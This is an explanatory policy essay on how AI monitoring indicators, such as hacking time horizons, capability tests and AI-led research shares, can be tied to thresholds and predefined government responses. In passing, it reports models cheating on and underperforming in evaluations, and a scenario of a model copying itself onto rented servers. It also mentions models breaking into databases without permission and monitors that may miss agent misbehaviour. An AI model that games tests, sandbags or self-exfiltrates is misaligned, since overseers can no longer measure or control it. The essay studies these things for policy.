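# How AI monitoring indicators become actionable for policy and are linked to predefined responses

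## What makes an indicator actionable

An AI monitoring indicator is a quantity measured repeatedly to inform decisions about artificial intelligence. Companies, governments and research institutes publish many of them, including test scores, the computing power used to build new systems, and counts of accidents and misuse. Publishing these figures does not oblige anyone to act. An indicator becomes actionable once people have decided what value should trigger a response, who must respond, and what they must do.

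Much of this measurement concerns frontier models, which *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025) describes as the most capable of the general-purpose models that power other AI products. A capability evaluation is a systematic test of what a model can do, such as whether it can find flaws in software. Training compute is the number of arithmetic operations (FLOP) used to train a model, and lawmakers often use it as a rough stand-in for capability. An AI incident is a failure or misuse of an AI system that causes harm or nearly does, though *Stress-testing AI incident escalation* (Gomez, Harré and colleagues, 2026) notes that regulators and incident databases disagree on whether near misses count.

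### From measurement to action

A household smoke alarm shows how an indicator can be linked to a predefined response. The indicator is the density of smoke in the hallway, which a sensor samples every few seconds. The threshold is the value at which the indicator's meaning for a decision changes, here the density at which the horn sounds. The household also needs a rule for what to do when it sounds: everyone leaves by the front stairs, one parent carries the baby, and the other calls the fire brigade from the street. A threshold together with such a rule is a trigger. The actions under the rule are the predefined response, meaning that someone chose, assigned and authorised them before there was any smoke. Lead time is the interval between the signal and the harm, perhaps three minutes before the stairs become impassable. The response, including any time spent deciding, has to fit within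 that interval.

Managers of endangered wildlife use nearly the same vocabulary. *Setting trigger points for evidence based threatened species management* (2022), a handbook for conservation staff from the New South Wales Department of Planning and Environment in Australia, describes a trigger point as a value, such as a population size, that sets off a previously chosen intervention when it is crossed. The handbook has six steps: define the decision, list the possible interventions, set the trigger points, monitor, evaluate the data, then revise the trigger points. It is sensible for managers to work out what they could do before they pick a number, because crossing a threshold changes nothing if no action is available.

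An indicator leads to action when someone interprets the measurement, compares it with a threshold, decides how to respond, carries out the response and then reviews it. Any of these steps can fail even when the others work.

Measurement fails when nobody has the data that the rule requires. A company may notice that thieves have copied a model's weights, the numbers that make up the trained model, but be unable to see what the thieves do with them. Gomez and colleagues point out that a rule triggered only by confirmed injury depends on something the company cannot observe.

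Assessors can misinterpret an indicator even when data is plentiful. At the peak of one episode, users of the chatbot Grok generated about 6,700 sexualised or otherwise intimate fake images of real people an hour without their consent. On the five-level severity scale that Gomez and colleagues use, a single image might rate a two or a three, while the pattern across millions of images reaches four or five. An assessor who rates the images one at a time never reaches the level that calls for escalation.

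A threshold may also have no decision attached to it. Before the New South Wales programme added trigger points, its staff used a traffic-light system to rate each species every year as on track or off track for its target. They still faced the hard question of when and how to step in once a population started to decline. Even when a decision is clearly needed, nobody may be responsible for making it. *Capability-Based Planning for AI Crisis Preparedness* (Mengesha, Collins and colleagues, 2026) describes a scenario in which an unreleased frontier model copies itself onto rented cloud computers. A government can work out today who would detect this, which agency would be responsible, and under what legal power that agency could order a shutdown, without any view on how likely the event is.

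The action also has to be possible in the time available. Mengesha and colleagues rated government capabilities, such as mobilising institutions or containing a deployed model, against a range of AI crises. They judged that in the great majority of cases a government could not field the capability in time unless it had prepared. The study was a pilot in which the team rated only 13 of its 65 capabilities and supplied the ratings itself, so the result is more an illustration of the problem than a measurement of it.

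People tend to leave out the review step. Without it, a household whose smoke alarm goes off every time toast burns will soon take out the battery, and then nothing measures smoke at all.

The idea that one failed part can disable a whole warning system is old in disaster management. In *Early warning system*, its standard definition, the United Nations disaster agency UNDRR lists four connected elements (knowledge of the risk, monitoring and forecasting, communication of the warning, and preparedness to respond) plus a feedback mechanism, and warns that failure in one could make the whole system fail. The definition is drawn from practice and includes no test of that claim. Gomez and colleagues come closer to testing it. They wrote an eight-step procedure for deciding which AI incidents need international attention and applied it to ten incidents. Under the procedure, five needed escalation,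 two needed an alert, and three dropped out. Where the procedure struggled, they found that the problem arose before the thresholds were applied, because data were missing or no one had defined the harms well enough to score. The ten incidents, which the researchers chose themselves, show how an undefined harm can go unscored and so never cross a threshold, but they cannot show how often this happens.

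### How tightly to bind the decision

The link between an indicator and a decision can be loose or tight. A dashboard, which is a regularly updated display of several indicators and their trends, is the loosest link because it provides information without requiring a response. A comply-or-explain rule is tighter because it requires the decision-maker to either follow the indicator or publish reasons for not doing so. An automatic trigger is the tightest because it leaves the decision-maker no choice once the indicator reaches a set value.

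A dashboard can work with imperfect measurements. The figures should be comparable from one period to the next, but they can be noisy, partial or even in conflict, because readers weigh them against everything else they know. The institution must also provide a reader with enough authority to act and some reason to act now instead of next quarter, which is harder. The New South Wales traffic lights had attentive readers but still did not settle when to act.

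A comply-or-explain rule requires decision-makers to justify not acting on an indicator. For example, the caretaker of an apartment block might have to either clear the building when the fire alarm sounds or explain to the residents in writing why he did not. The alarm must be reliable enough that ignoring it requires a reason, but it need not be perfect, because the caretaker can check for a false alarm. The institution must name a decision-maker, set a deadline, and provide an audience that reads the explanations and can impose consequences for poor ones. Without that audience, explaining becomes a formality, and decision-makers can ignore the indicator as they could before the rule.

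A fire sprinkler responds automatically when heat bursts a glass bulb in the pipe, without anyone deciding whether to release the water. An automatic response depends almost entirely on the measurement, which must track the danger closely, arrive in time, give the same result whoever takes it, and be hard for people with an interest in the result to manipulate. The institution must have legal authority, money and staff in place beforehand, along with an exit rule that sets the condition for relaxing or ending the response. AI companies' if-then commitments, promises that stated protections will be in place if a model shows a stated ability, are meant to be close to automatic.

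An automatic trigger needs more certainty when the response it sets off is more disruptive. Gomez and colleagues recount that under the World Health Organization's International Health Regulations, a single case of smallpox obliges a country to notify the organisation. That works partly because notification is a small burden compared with an outbreak. A rule that closed borders after a single case would need much more confidence in the diagnosis. One system can therefore sensibly require automatic reporting or investigation early on and leave the more disruptive measures to a later comply-or-explain decision.

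Some harms are poorly suited to automatic triggers, no matter how good the data is. OpenAI has estimated that about 0.07% of ChatGPT's weekly users, around 500,000 people, show risk factors for psychosis, mania or suicidal thinking. A trigger that fires whenever such users exist would always be on, and officials would soon ignore it. Gomez and colleagues suggest copying how banks handle fraud: they expect some losses and escalate when losses exceed a set tolerance. Under this approach, the useful signal is an abnormal change in the rate, severity or spread of the harm.

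### The evidence dilemma

The points so far apply equally to smoke, parrots and AI, but the state of the evidence sets AI apart. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), an assessment by more than 100 experts, describes an "evidence dilemma" in which policymakers who act early may impose useless or harmful measures, while those who wait for conclusive data may leave society exposed in the meantime.

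Part of the trouble is that the best AI systems improve from month to month, while a major law typically takes years to draft, negotiate and put into effect. For example, after several governments had adopted rules with thresholds based on training compute, developers learned to get better results by letting a model compute for longer when it answers a question. This made training compute a weaker guide to what a model can do.

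The evidence also arrives slowly and is hard to interpret. Bengio and colleagues report that performance in tests before release does not reliably predict behaviour in real use, that models sometimes underperform when tested, and that developers keep much of the relevant information to themselves. Knowing what a model can do also does not establish what harm will follow. Régis, Tiedrich and Bérubé (2026) use hacking as an example in *How can policymakers manage AI risks under uncertainty?*, a post on the policy blog of the OECD, an intergovernmental economic body. They write that officials may know that AI can help with certain cyber tasks but have no sound estimate of how much it will increase the number or severity of attacks across an economy.

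For some risks, the dilemma between acting prematurely and acting late has eased a little. *Trust but Verify* (Singer, Bateman and colleagues, 2026), a Carnegie Endowment study of California's frontier AI law, SB 53, observes that dangers which were hypothetical a year earlier are now on record, including models that found and exploited unknown software flaws and got into outside databases without permission. There is still no proof of how often such incidents will occur or how bad they will get, and the study still describes policymakers as caught in the dilemma. It presents SB 53 as a way to ease the dilemma by producing evidence for later rules.

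A trigger lets officials decide now what evidence would be enough to act on and what they would then do, while delaying the burdensome part of the response until that evidence arrives. This helps only if the chosen indicator changes early enough for officials to carry out the response before the harm occurs.

### Deciding before the event

The plainest argument for settling the response in advance is speed. Chatham House, the London institute for international affairs, expects that improvising entirely would take too long in an AI crisis, such as one involving AI-enabled biological weapons, and that ready-made options would let states move quickly. It adds that whether anyone uses those options will still depend on political will at the time.

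Agreeing on responses in advance also leaves less to bargain over. When a company's model is about to cross a threshold, the company, its customers and its rivals all have a stake in where that threshold sits. A year earlier, it is harder for any of them to know who will lose. Conservation managers face a similar problem. Cook, de Bie and colleagues, in *Decision triggers are a critical part of evidence-based conservation*, describe the choice of if, when and how to intervene as complex, and the NSW Department of Planning and Environment insists that staff set trigger points before a decline, never in reaction to it. Advance rules are also predictable, so a developer who knows which test result will bring which obligation can build the protections while the model is still in training. According to Mengesha and colleagues, if-then commitments fix who acts and how without anyone having to predict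 when action will be needed.

Parties can dispute the threshold instead of the response, which weakens the argument about bargaining. Mengesha and colleagues cite climate negotiations, where disagreement about where a threshold lies, or whether the world has crossed it, can block joint action, and they expect the same of AI. A clear measurement reduces disagreement about whether a threshold has been crossed but does little to settle where it lies.

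A badly placed threshold is still binding, and like any other rule it can gain lawyers, compliance staff and people who defend it. Early choices in technology policy tend to persist, which Bommasani and colleagues illustrate with the history of the internet. They call thresholds "often imperfect but necessary tools" and want lawmakers to provide from the start for changing the number and, if necessary, replacing the metric.

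The most serious objection to predefined responses is that people predict the future badly. Pandemic influenza topped the United Kingdom's national risk register from 2008 to 2020. The country prepared for it, but then faced COVID-19, which people without symptoms could spread. Mengesha and colleagues take this as evidence that plans for one scenario rarely carry over to another. This is a strong argument against detailed scripts, but a weaker one against deciding in advance who has authority, who pays and who must be told, because those arrangements would have helped in either pandemic.

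Several writers conclude that governments should rely less on predicted probabilities. They distinguish risk, where the likelihood and severity of an event can be estimated, from uncertainty, where at least one of them cannot be estimated reliably. *Regulating artificial intelligence in a world of uncertainty*, from the American Enterprise Institute, a Washington think tank, argues that risk management suits older, rule-based software but fits badly with generative models, which keep adapting and interact with unpredictable human systems. In a guide written with support from Mila, the Montreal AI institute, Régis, Tiedrich and Bérubé recommend building resilience by reducing vulnerabilities, keeping harm from spreading, and preserving the ability to adapt as knowledge grows.

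Britain's national security risk assessment shows what reliance on probabilities can leave out. It excludes emerging risks more than two years away, and any that assessors think less likely than once in 100,000 years. Mengesha and colleagues would instead take a deliberately varied set of crises and ask which government capabilities help in many of them. They concede that a broad enough set of crises yields far more desirable capabilities than any budget could cover. In their pilot, most of the rules they tried for choosing among capabilities gave nearly the same order, with mobilising institutions and joint international action close to the top. If a full study confirmed that, a government could start preparing before it had agreed on any probabilities. It would still need indicators, because it would redo the exercise whenever monitored conditions crossed signposts it had set beforehand.

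## Choosing what to measure about AI

Before choosing which number to collect for an AI indicator, a government or company should name the decision the indicator will inform and the person who makes that decision, describe the harm and the steps that lead to it, and look for the earliest step that anyone can observe.

### Starting from the decision

A government might expect AI models to become able to carry out cyberattacks lasting hours or days, breaking into a network and working through it without skilled human help. It would want to warn the people who defend hospitals, banks and power grids before that happens, and to restrict the release of any model with that ability.

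Different people make those two decisions. The head of the national cyber agency can send a warning on fairly rough evidence, because a premature warning would cause only some overtime and a little lost credibility. The technology minister, who would restrict the release, needs evidence that will survive a challenge from the developer's lawyers, and needs it before the model is released. These requirements rule out many published figures. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, the page where this nonprofit tester posts its best-known measurements, covers only public models, so its figures usually appear too late for the minister's decision.

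Describing the harm keeps the list of candidates short. *A Sketch of Potential Tripwire Capabilities for AI* (Karnofsky, 2024) sets out criteria for "tripwires", meaning AI abilities that should trigger costly protections. The ability could plausibly endanger society if a company released the model widely without protections. It must carry a nontrivial chance of more than $100 billion in damage, or a substantial chance of more than $10 billion. The protections must also be difficult, because those that take only a week need no advance commitment. Fraud may fail the damage test, because banks would probably improve their detection after the first cases. Karnofsky calls this a sketch, and when he wrote it nobody had published an in-depth threat analysis for any of his tripwires. The dollar figures are more useful for ruling out candidates than as estimates.

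Hacking stays on his list, and for the imagined government the path to harm starts when a developer trains a model that can find flaws in software and use them to break in. A later model can carry out many such steps in sequence without help. Attackers then obtain that model after it is released, stolen or imitated, and use it against a hospital that has not updated its systems. Officials cannot see the attackers' plans, and by the time the hospital reports a break-in, the harm has happened. The earliest thing officials can observe is how far an unreleased model gets on hacking tasks in a laboratory.

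To turn that step into a measure, Karnofsky suggests first describing the hardest relevant test that anyone could in principle run within a year or so, which he calls a limit eval. For biological weapons, the test might be whether a model can guide an amateur through a safe task as difficult as making such a weapon. Test designers can then build tests that are easier to run and that check for skills the hard test requires. A model that fails one of these would very likely fail the hard test too, so failure is reassuring. A pass leaves it unclear whether the model would pass the hard test, and better models pass more of the easier-to-run tests.

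Choosing indicators because the data is already available tends to produce numbers that nobody can use. OpenAI can easily log how long its AI agents run, and in September 2026 it reported 3.1 eight-hour agent workdays for every human workday in its research organisation. *OpenAI now runs 3.1 AI-agent workdays for every human research day* (Popular AI, 2026) points out that this measures running time, not discoveries, successful experiments or researcher productivity. If the figure doubled next year, it would be hard to say what a minister should do differently, because agents doing valuable work and agents making no progress would both raise it.

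### Comparing the kinds of indicator

No kind of indicator does well on every count. The trade-offs look roughly like this:

| Indicator | Closeness to harm | Lead time | Cost | Ease of gaming | Who holds the data |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training compute | Distant | Long; known before the model exists | Low | Moderate; developers can get more from less compute | Developer |
| Capability tests | Medium | Months, if testers run them before release | High and rising | Moderate to high; cheating, leaked tasks, underperformance | Developer and the testers it admits |
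| Estimated risk | Close, if the estimate is sound | Long in principle | High | High; the assumptions drive the answer | Whoever builds the estimate |
| Incidents | Closest | None for the first harm, some for repeats | Low to moderate | Moderate; victims and companies can stay quiet | Victims, companies, journalists |
| Spread of use | Distant on its own | Varies | Low | Low | Companies and survey firms |
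| Share of AI research done by AI | Distant | Potentially long | Moderate | High; the company defines and grades the tasks | Developer |
| Strength of safeguards | Medium | Short | High; experts must try to break them | Moderate | Developer and the testers it admits |

Training compute appeals to lawmakers because it is easy to measure. Frontier Model Forum's *Thresholds for Frontier AI Safety Frameworks* (2025), a brief from an association of AI developers, supports using it only as a first filter. A compute threshold can miss a small model with dangerous abilities and leave evaluators with too many large models that have none.

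Estimating the risk itself would be better than measuring capabilities if anyone could do it reliably. Aviation regulators set an acceptable probability of catastrophic failure per flight hour, relying on long records and an understanding of how aircraft fail. AI has little historical data and could fail in many new ways, so the forum chooses capability thresholds as a workable compromise. Its members had mostly adopted such thresholds already, so their preference is not independent support. Still, the reasoning seems right for hacking, because testers can measure whether a model breaks into a practice network, but nobody can measure the yearly probability of a billion-dollar attack.

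The tests have become expensive, though. *We're actually running out of benchmarks to upper bound AI*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, says academics were shocked in 2024 when one science test cost about $100,000. It estimates that timing two specialists on each of 50 new 32-hour tasks would now take at least 3,200 hours and could easily cost more than $1 million, not including the cost of writing the tasks.

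Cheating by a model can make an otherwise sound test unreliable. In June 2026, METR tried to measure how long a task GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model, could complete, and found that the model cheated on some tasks. Metavert's *METR Benchmarking* reports an estimate of about 11 hours if cheating counts as failure, about 71 if those runs are excluded, and more than 270 if cheating counts as success. METR considered none of the three estimates robust. The estimate would have exceeded a policy trigger of 40 hours under the second and third scoring rules but not the first.

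How much an ability matters also depends on who can use it. Hacking skill is less dangerous in a closely monitored model than in one that anyone can download and modify. Measures of use and safeguards help capture these differences, but neither is very informative on its own, because millions of people may use a harmless chatbot and a weak model may have excellent safeguards.

### Abilities that appear before the dangerous one

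Capability tests give more lead time when they look for the parts of a dangerous ability as well as the whole. *Precursory Capabilities* (2025), by Apollo Research, an organisation that studies deceptive behaviour in AI, defines precursory capabilities as smaller skills that a model must have before it can have the dangerous one. Apollo arranges them in zones, from basic skills to the "red line" where the risk becomes unacceptable. It wants developers to report each skill to government institutes when they first identify it, before they deploy the model. The institutes would then alert one another. The same skills could serve as finer-grained triggers in companies' own safety policies.

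In the hacking example, a model would have to recognise a flaw in a program, write code that exploits it, use one captured machine to reach another, and recover when a step fails. A government that tracked each of these skills could warn defenders when models became good at writing exploits, and prepare the release restriction when they began to get from one captured machine to the next. If it tracked only the complete attack, it would not find out until a model could already carry one out.

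Tracking precursor skills depends on listing the right ones. Apollo's example, a chain of skills leading to an AI that schemes against its developers, is an illustration, not a finding about the order in which models learn. Human experience is an unreliable guide to that order because models struggle with some tasks that people do quickly and do well on others that people find hard. The list can also omit a route to harm. For example, a model that is poor at exploiting software might still get into a hospital's computer systems by persuading a receptionist to read out a password. A model's lack of a precursor skill is therefore good evidence of safety only if every plausible route to the harm requires that skill.

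Early precursors can also become outdated as warnings. Once most new models can write exploits, that skill no longer distinguishes a worrying model from an ordinary one, so officials have to monitor a later precursor instead.

### What existing dashboards measure

Several organisations already publish the kind of data that a trigger would need. The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) has tested frontier models since November 2023. *5 key findings from our first Frontier AI Trends Report* explains that AISI had previously shared its results mainly within government and with AI companies. Its first public overview, published in December 2025, covers hacking, biology and chemistry, autonomous behaviour, safeguards and influence over people, according to the *Frontier AI Trends report factsheet* (2025). The *Frontier AI Trends Report* found that models completed apprentice-level hacking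 tasks half the time, up from just over 10% in early 2024.

AISI updates its findings between such reports as new models arrive. *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*, published by AISI in 2026, tracks the length of the hacking tasks that models can complete. In November 2025, AISI estimated that this length was doubling every eight months. By February 2026, its estimate was 4.7 months, and two later models, Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5, substantially exceeded that trend. AISI says it tracks this rate to help governments prepare, and it works with the National Cyber Security Centre, which advises businesses. This links the measure to decisions more closely than most dashboards do, but the stated purpose does not commit any official to act when the doubling time reaches a particular value.

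METR's time horizon is the best-known measure of this kind. METR pays skilled professionals to attempt software, machine-learning and security tasks, and averages the times of those who succeed. It then runs an AI model on the same tasks and fits a curve for the chance p that the model completes a task that takes a person time t:

p(t) = 1 / (1 + e^−(a − b·log t))

Here a reflects the model's general ability and b how steeply its success falls as tasks get longer. The 50% time horizon is the value of t at which p is one half, or e^(a/b). The stricter 80% horizon is always shorter. Models usually finish tasks several times faster than people, so neither figure is the time a model spends working. The horizon also does not divide tasks neatly into possible and impossible. GPT-5 had a 50% horizon of about two hours and 17 minutes, and on tasks of around that length it always succeeded at a third,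 always failed at another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

METR adds models irregularly and warns that its page is not a complete record of the most capable ones. Each evaluation takes at least one to two weeks. In May 2026, METR noted that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable because so few of its tasks were that long. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), an update dated 20 November 2026, added longer and more open-ended tasks. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) relays the main figures from the update. Recent models such as GPT-6 Astra can finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and the length of the tasks models can finish doubles roughly every 3.6 months. The models did much worse where success depends on judgement. When METR asked them to design new AI evaluations,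 its staff found none of the results useful, according to *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (Newsroom America, 2026).

Statisticians have since re-examined METR's numbers, with mixed results for anyone hoping to base a trigger on them. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) carried the uncertainty in the human times through to the final figures. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis. The horizons themselves were less certain, because a systematic error as large as the usual difference between people would shift them by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) found that tasks hardly get harder for AI between about two and 30 minutes of human time. A jump from three minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than a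 jump from 30 minutes to five hours, though both are tenfold. An official who treats every doubling as the same amount of progress will misjudge the trend.

Epoch AI, a research group, maintains datasets on models, data centres, chip sales and public use of AI, along with an index that combines many test results. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated?* found faster progress on three measures, concentrated in programming and mathematics, where a computer can check the answer. High scores on the index do not translate easily into performance at work. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, tested the two models at the top of the index and four others on tasks from Epoch's office, and none met the standard Epoch expects of its employees. Epoch has no power to act on these findings, but others can use its data.

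The OECD's AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor collects cases where AI caused harm or could have, largely from news reports. It updates continually, but its count rises when journalists become more interested in AI as well as when AI does more harm. It is therefore useful for finding new kinds of harm, but its count is a poor basis for triggering a policy response automatically.

The International AI Safety Report is published about once a year and mostly reviews other people's measurements. Tiedrich (2026), in *A five-step roadmap to closing the AI evaluation gap*, notes that inflated scores or unrealistic test conditions can cause the gap between test results and real use that the 2026 edition described. More than 30 countries and international organisations back the report, so it has an unusually good audience among governments. It is meant to inform their decisions in general and is not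 tied to any particular one.

### How much AI research AI does

In 2026, AI companies began to publish measures of how far AI has taken over AI research. These measures matter because of recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems design and build more capable AI systems with little or no human input. If that process sped up, policymakers would have less time to respond than the past trend in any other indicator suggests.

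Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposes tracking how much research AI does, how well people oversee AI agents, and how the company divides its computing power. It reports that Anthropic's model, Claude, led about 26% of the company's AI research and development work in August 2026, up from less than 1% in February.

*Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026), from the Chinese technology outlet IT Home (IT之家), describes how Anthropic measured AI's role in its internal AI research and development. Anthropic drew about 15,000 research tasks from its July work records, Slack messages and other documents, and sorted them into 542 categories at several levels of detail. Claude then investigated how staff carried out each kind of task, and a separate Claude model rated the AI's role on a six-level scale from no involvement to full autonomy.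 The article reports that Claude led 26% of the work, meaning that it did most of a task from a high-level instruction while a person supervised. More than 90% of the work involved at least close collaboration with AI, and none of it was fully autonomous.

The main weakness of this measure is that Claude grades Claude. A judge model with a slightly loose definition of "leading" could count much more work as meeting it, and a newer judge might apply a different threshold, so part of any rise could come from the grading. The sample may also miss tasks that leave few written traces, such as deciding which research direction to drop. The jump from under 1% to 26% in six months is large enough that it probably reflects a real change, but the exact level, which a trigger would depend on, is much less certain.

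Anthropic's oversight figures are even harder to interpret. In August, its monitoring system blocked about one in every 47,000 agent actions, out of more than a billion. The agents might rarely have tried anything dangerous, or the monitor might have missed most of what they tried. A better measure would be the share of deliberately planted bad actions that the monitor catches, because it is known which actions it should catch. Anthropic similarly notes that safety research's share of its total computing power understates the effort, because this research often needs less computing power than training a frontier model.

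OpenAI measures how often its AI agents complete research tasks. Its September report, *Research acceleration* (2026), announced that the company had built an "automated research intern" able to do well-defined tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. A November follow-up, also titled *Research acceleration* (2026), estimated that in October OpenAI's agents finished 46% of the research tasks that would take a person two to four hours. Success rates varied widely by type of task. *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports that the agents succeeded at 79% of jobs monitoring training runs but failed at 75% of complex coding tasks for inference, the software that runs finished models.

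These are real tasks, so they are more informative than exam questions, but researchers choose which ones to hand over. The completion rate could stay flat as agents improve if researchers trust them with harder work, or rise without any improvement if researchers learn to hand over only what agents do well. OpenAI itself cautioned in September that overall progress would probably not keep pace with such figures because research has many bottlenecks.

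Experiments avoid the problem of self-selected work. METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026) reports an experiment in which every participant had the same job, making a training script run faster, and was randomly assigned one of two Claude models. People using the newer Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to get as far as people using Opus 4.6 got in eight, a speed-up of 1.8 times. Random assignment makes it easier to attribute this difference to the models. However, the experiment was a pilot on a single task, and it compared a newer model with an older one rather than with working without AI.

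Companies' internal data can also reveal errors in outside benchmarks. Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, used models' scores on Epoch's index to estimate their METR-style time horizons, then compared these with the length of task the models complete in the companies' own work. At 80% reliability, the estimated horizon was 33 times as long as OpenAI's internal figure and 41 times as long as Google's. The conversion from index score to horizon is unreliable, as Naam's critics pointed out, but only a very large conversion error could explain the whole gap.

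He could not do the same for Anthropic, which had released less detailed data. A METR study from early November suggested that AI might be doubling the pace of progress at Anthropic, but Naam says Anthropic insisted on the study's heavy redactions. Anthropic plans to give outside evaluators access comparable to that of its own risk teams, so they can check safety practices and monitor these metrics. Until that happens, a government that tied a decision to the 26% figure would be relying on a number that the regulated company defines, collects and grades.

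### An indicator for hacking ability

The imagined government can now choose to measure the length of hacking task that a model completes unaided four times out of five, with length counted in the hours a skilled human would need. AISI already measures something very similar, and it estimated 16 minutes for Claude Sonnet 4.5, a 2025 model.

The measure fits the harm because the government is worried about an attack that continues for a long time without human help. Ministers and hospital managers can also understand hours of skilled work without knowing how a test is built. Testers can take the measurement before release, when the minister still has a choice. The trend has also been steady enough to give some advance notice. AISI's doubling time is 4.7 months, and it stays between 4.1 and 5.0 months when any single model is left out. METR's separate set of software tasks implies a doubling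 time of 4.2 months.

An alternative measure is a model's score on a test of exploit writing. Such a test is cheaper to run, and it isolates a skill that every software break-in requires. But OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reports that the model scored 100% on one such test, ExploitBench, up from 78.5% for its predecessor, so that test can no longer register improvement. Astra scored 42.4% on a harder test, ExploitGym, which leaves plenty of room to measure further gains. However, the percentage of exploits a model writes does not show whether it can keep an attack going for two days. The score is therefore more useful as an early sign that feeds into the cyber agency's warning than as a basis for restricting a release.

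The other candidate measure is a count of real attacks in which criminals used AI. It has an advantage over any laboratory test because the victims were defending themselves, whereas AISI's practice networks are small and undefended and its testers give the model a way in. But the count comes too late for the minister, who wants to restrict a model before it contributes to such attacks. Victims may take weeks to discover a break-in, may keep it quiet, and often cannot tell whether AI was involved. The government should still collect the figure to check whether long laboratory horizons do come before more serious attacks.

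The chosen indicator needs work before anyone can rely on it. The longest task in AISI's set takes a skilled human 12 hours, and only six take eight hours or more. Claude Mythos Preview completed all six every time, which puts it at the limit of what the set can measure. AISI timed human experts on just over a third of its tasks and used expert estimates for the rest. A government worried about attacks that last days has to pay for tasks of that length and for people to time them. It also has to keep the tasks private so that models cannot learn them in training. AISI is already building harder practice networks with active defences.

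Testers also have to decide how much computing effort to allow. AISI caps each attempt at 2.5 million tokens, the chunks of text that a model reads and writes, so that it can compare models over time. Results under this cap understate what a model can do. AISI allowed up to 100 million tokens on its practice networks, and performance would probably have kept improving beyond that. The capped results are suitable for tracking the trend, but the release decision should use a generous token budget, because a serious attacker would pay for one. Testers should also repeat the measurement on later versions of the same model. A newer version of Mythos Preview was the first to complete both of AISI's practice networks. It completed one network in six out of ten attempts and the other in three.

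Even careful measurement will leave the level of hacking horizons uncertain. If they are as sensitive to the human timings as METR's software horizons, estimates could be off by a factor of 2.3. With a doubling every four months, that error would shift the estimated date at which a model reaches any given horizon length by about five months.

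## Setting the threshold

The imagined government has chosen its indicator, the length of hacking task that a model completes unaided four times out of five, and now needs to choose the value at which it will act. Officials will restrict harmless models if the value is too low, and attackers will be using a dangerous model before anyone responds if it is too high. Economists have worked on this trade-off since the 1990s, when they began looking for early signs of currency and banking crises. They set their thresholds using data from past crises. AI has had no catastrophe to provide such data, so part of their method carries over and the rest needs a substitute.

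### Missed signals and false alarms

An economist using the signalling approach divides the past into periods, such as quarters, and checks whether the indicator was above the threshold in each one and whether a crisis followed within a set time. The missed-signal rate, T1, is the share of pre-crisis periods in which the indicator stayed below the threshold. The false-alarm rate, T2, is the share of calm periods in which it was above it. Raising the threshold tends to lower T2 and raise T1.

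Alessi and Detken (2009), in *'Real Time' Early Warning Indicators for Costly Asset Price Boom/Bust Cycles*, combine the two rates into a single loss, which the decision-maker wants to keep small:

L = θ·T1 + (1 − θ)·T2

The weight θ (theta) lies between 0 and 1 and expresses how much the decision-maker minds missing a crisis compared with raising a false alarm.

In an invented record with 10 periods before a crisis and 30 calm ones, a low threshold, A, misses 2 of the 10 and gives 12 false alarms, so T1 is 0.2 and T2 is 0.4. A higher threshold, B, misses 5 and gives 3 false alarms, so T1 is 0.5 and T2 is 0.1.

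| θ | Loss with A | Loss with B | Usefulness of A | Usefulness of B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 0.34 | 0.22 | −0.04 | 0.08 |
| 0.5 | 0.30 | 0.30 | 0.20 | 0.20 |
| 0.7 | 0.26 | 0.38 | 0.04 | −0.08 |

The two thresholds are equally good when θ is 0.5. Threshold A is better for someone who mainly fears missing a crisis, and threshold B is better for someone who mainly fears false alarms.

Usefulness measures how much the indicator reduces an official's loss compared with having no indicator. Without it, the official must either never act, which gives a loss of θ, or always act, which gives a loss of 1 − θ. Usefulness is the smaller of these losses minus the loss from using the indicator, which is min(θ, 1 − θ) − L. The negative values in the table mean that a badly chosen threshold can be worse than none. For example, an official with a θ of 0.7 would do better to always act than to follow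 threshold B.

Ministers could say how many false alarms they would accept to avoid one miss, though few could name their θ. The invented record has three calm periods for each pre-crisis one, so a θ of 0.5 treats a miss as being as bad as three false alarms, and a θ of 0.7 treats it as being as bad as seven. Moving from B to A catches three more pre-crisis periods and adds nine false alarms, which is worthwhile only if a miss is more than three times as bad as a false alarm. This conversion depends on how rare crises are, so θ has to change with their frequency if the harm assigned to each individual error is to stay the same, as Sarlin and von Schweinitz (2017) point out in *Optimizing policymakers' loss functions in crisis prediction*.

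People who hear an alarm care about how often it is right. A sounds 20 times and is right 8 times (40%), while B sounds 8 times and is right 5 times (62.5%). Both percentages drop sharply when crises are rarer. With 300 calm periods instead of 30 and the same error rates, only 6% of A's alarms and 14% of B's would be true. Most alarms about a very rare AI catastrophe would therefore probably be false, even if the test were good. Banking indicators do better than that. In *Early warning indicators of banking crises*, Aldasoro, Borio and Drehmann chose thresholds that caught at least two thirds of past crises, and found that a crisis followed a breach only about half the time.

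Some of these alarms are false only because of how false alarms are defined. Aldasoro and colleagues count a signal as correct only if a crisis follows within three years, so a signal that comes six years ahead counts as false even if it correctly detected the growing danger. A successful response can also make a true alarm look false. Alessi and Detken observe that a central banker who acts on a correct signal may still face criticism for being too strict, because nobody can see the crash that would otherwise have happened.

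### Comparing indicators

Officials may want to compare indicators before choosing a threshold. One common measure is the noise-to-signal ratio, T2 ÷ (1 − T1), which divides the false-alarm rate by the share of pre-crisis periods caught. Lower is better, and random signals score 1. A scores 0.5 and B scores 0.2.

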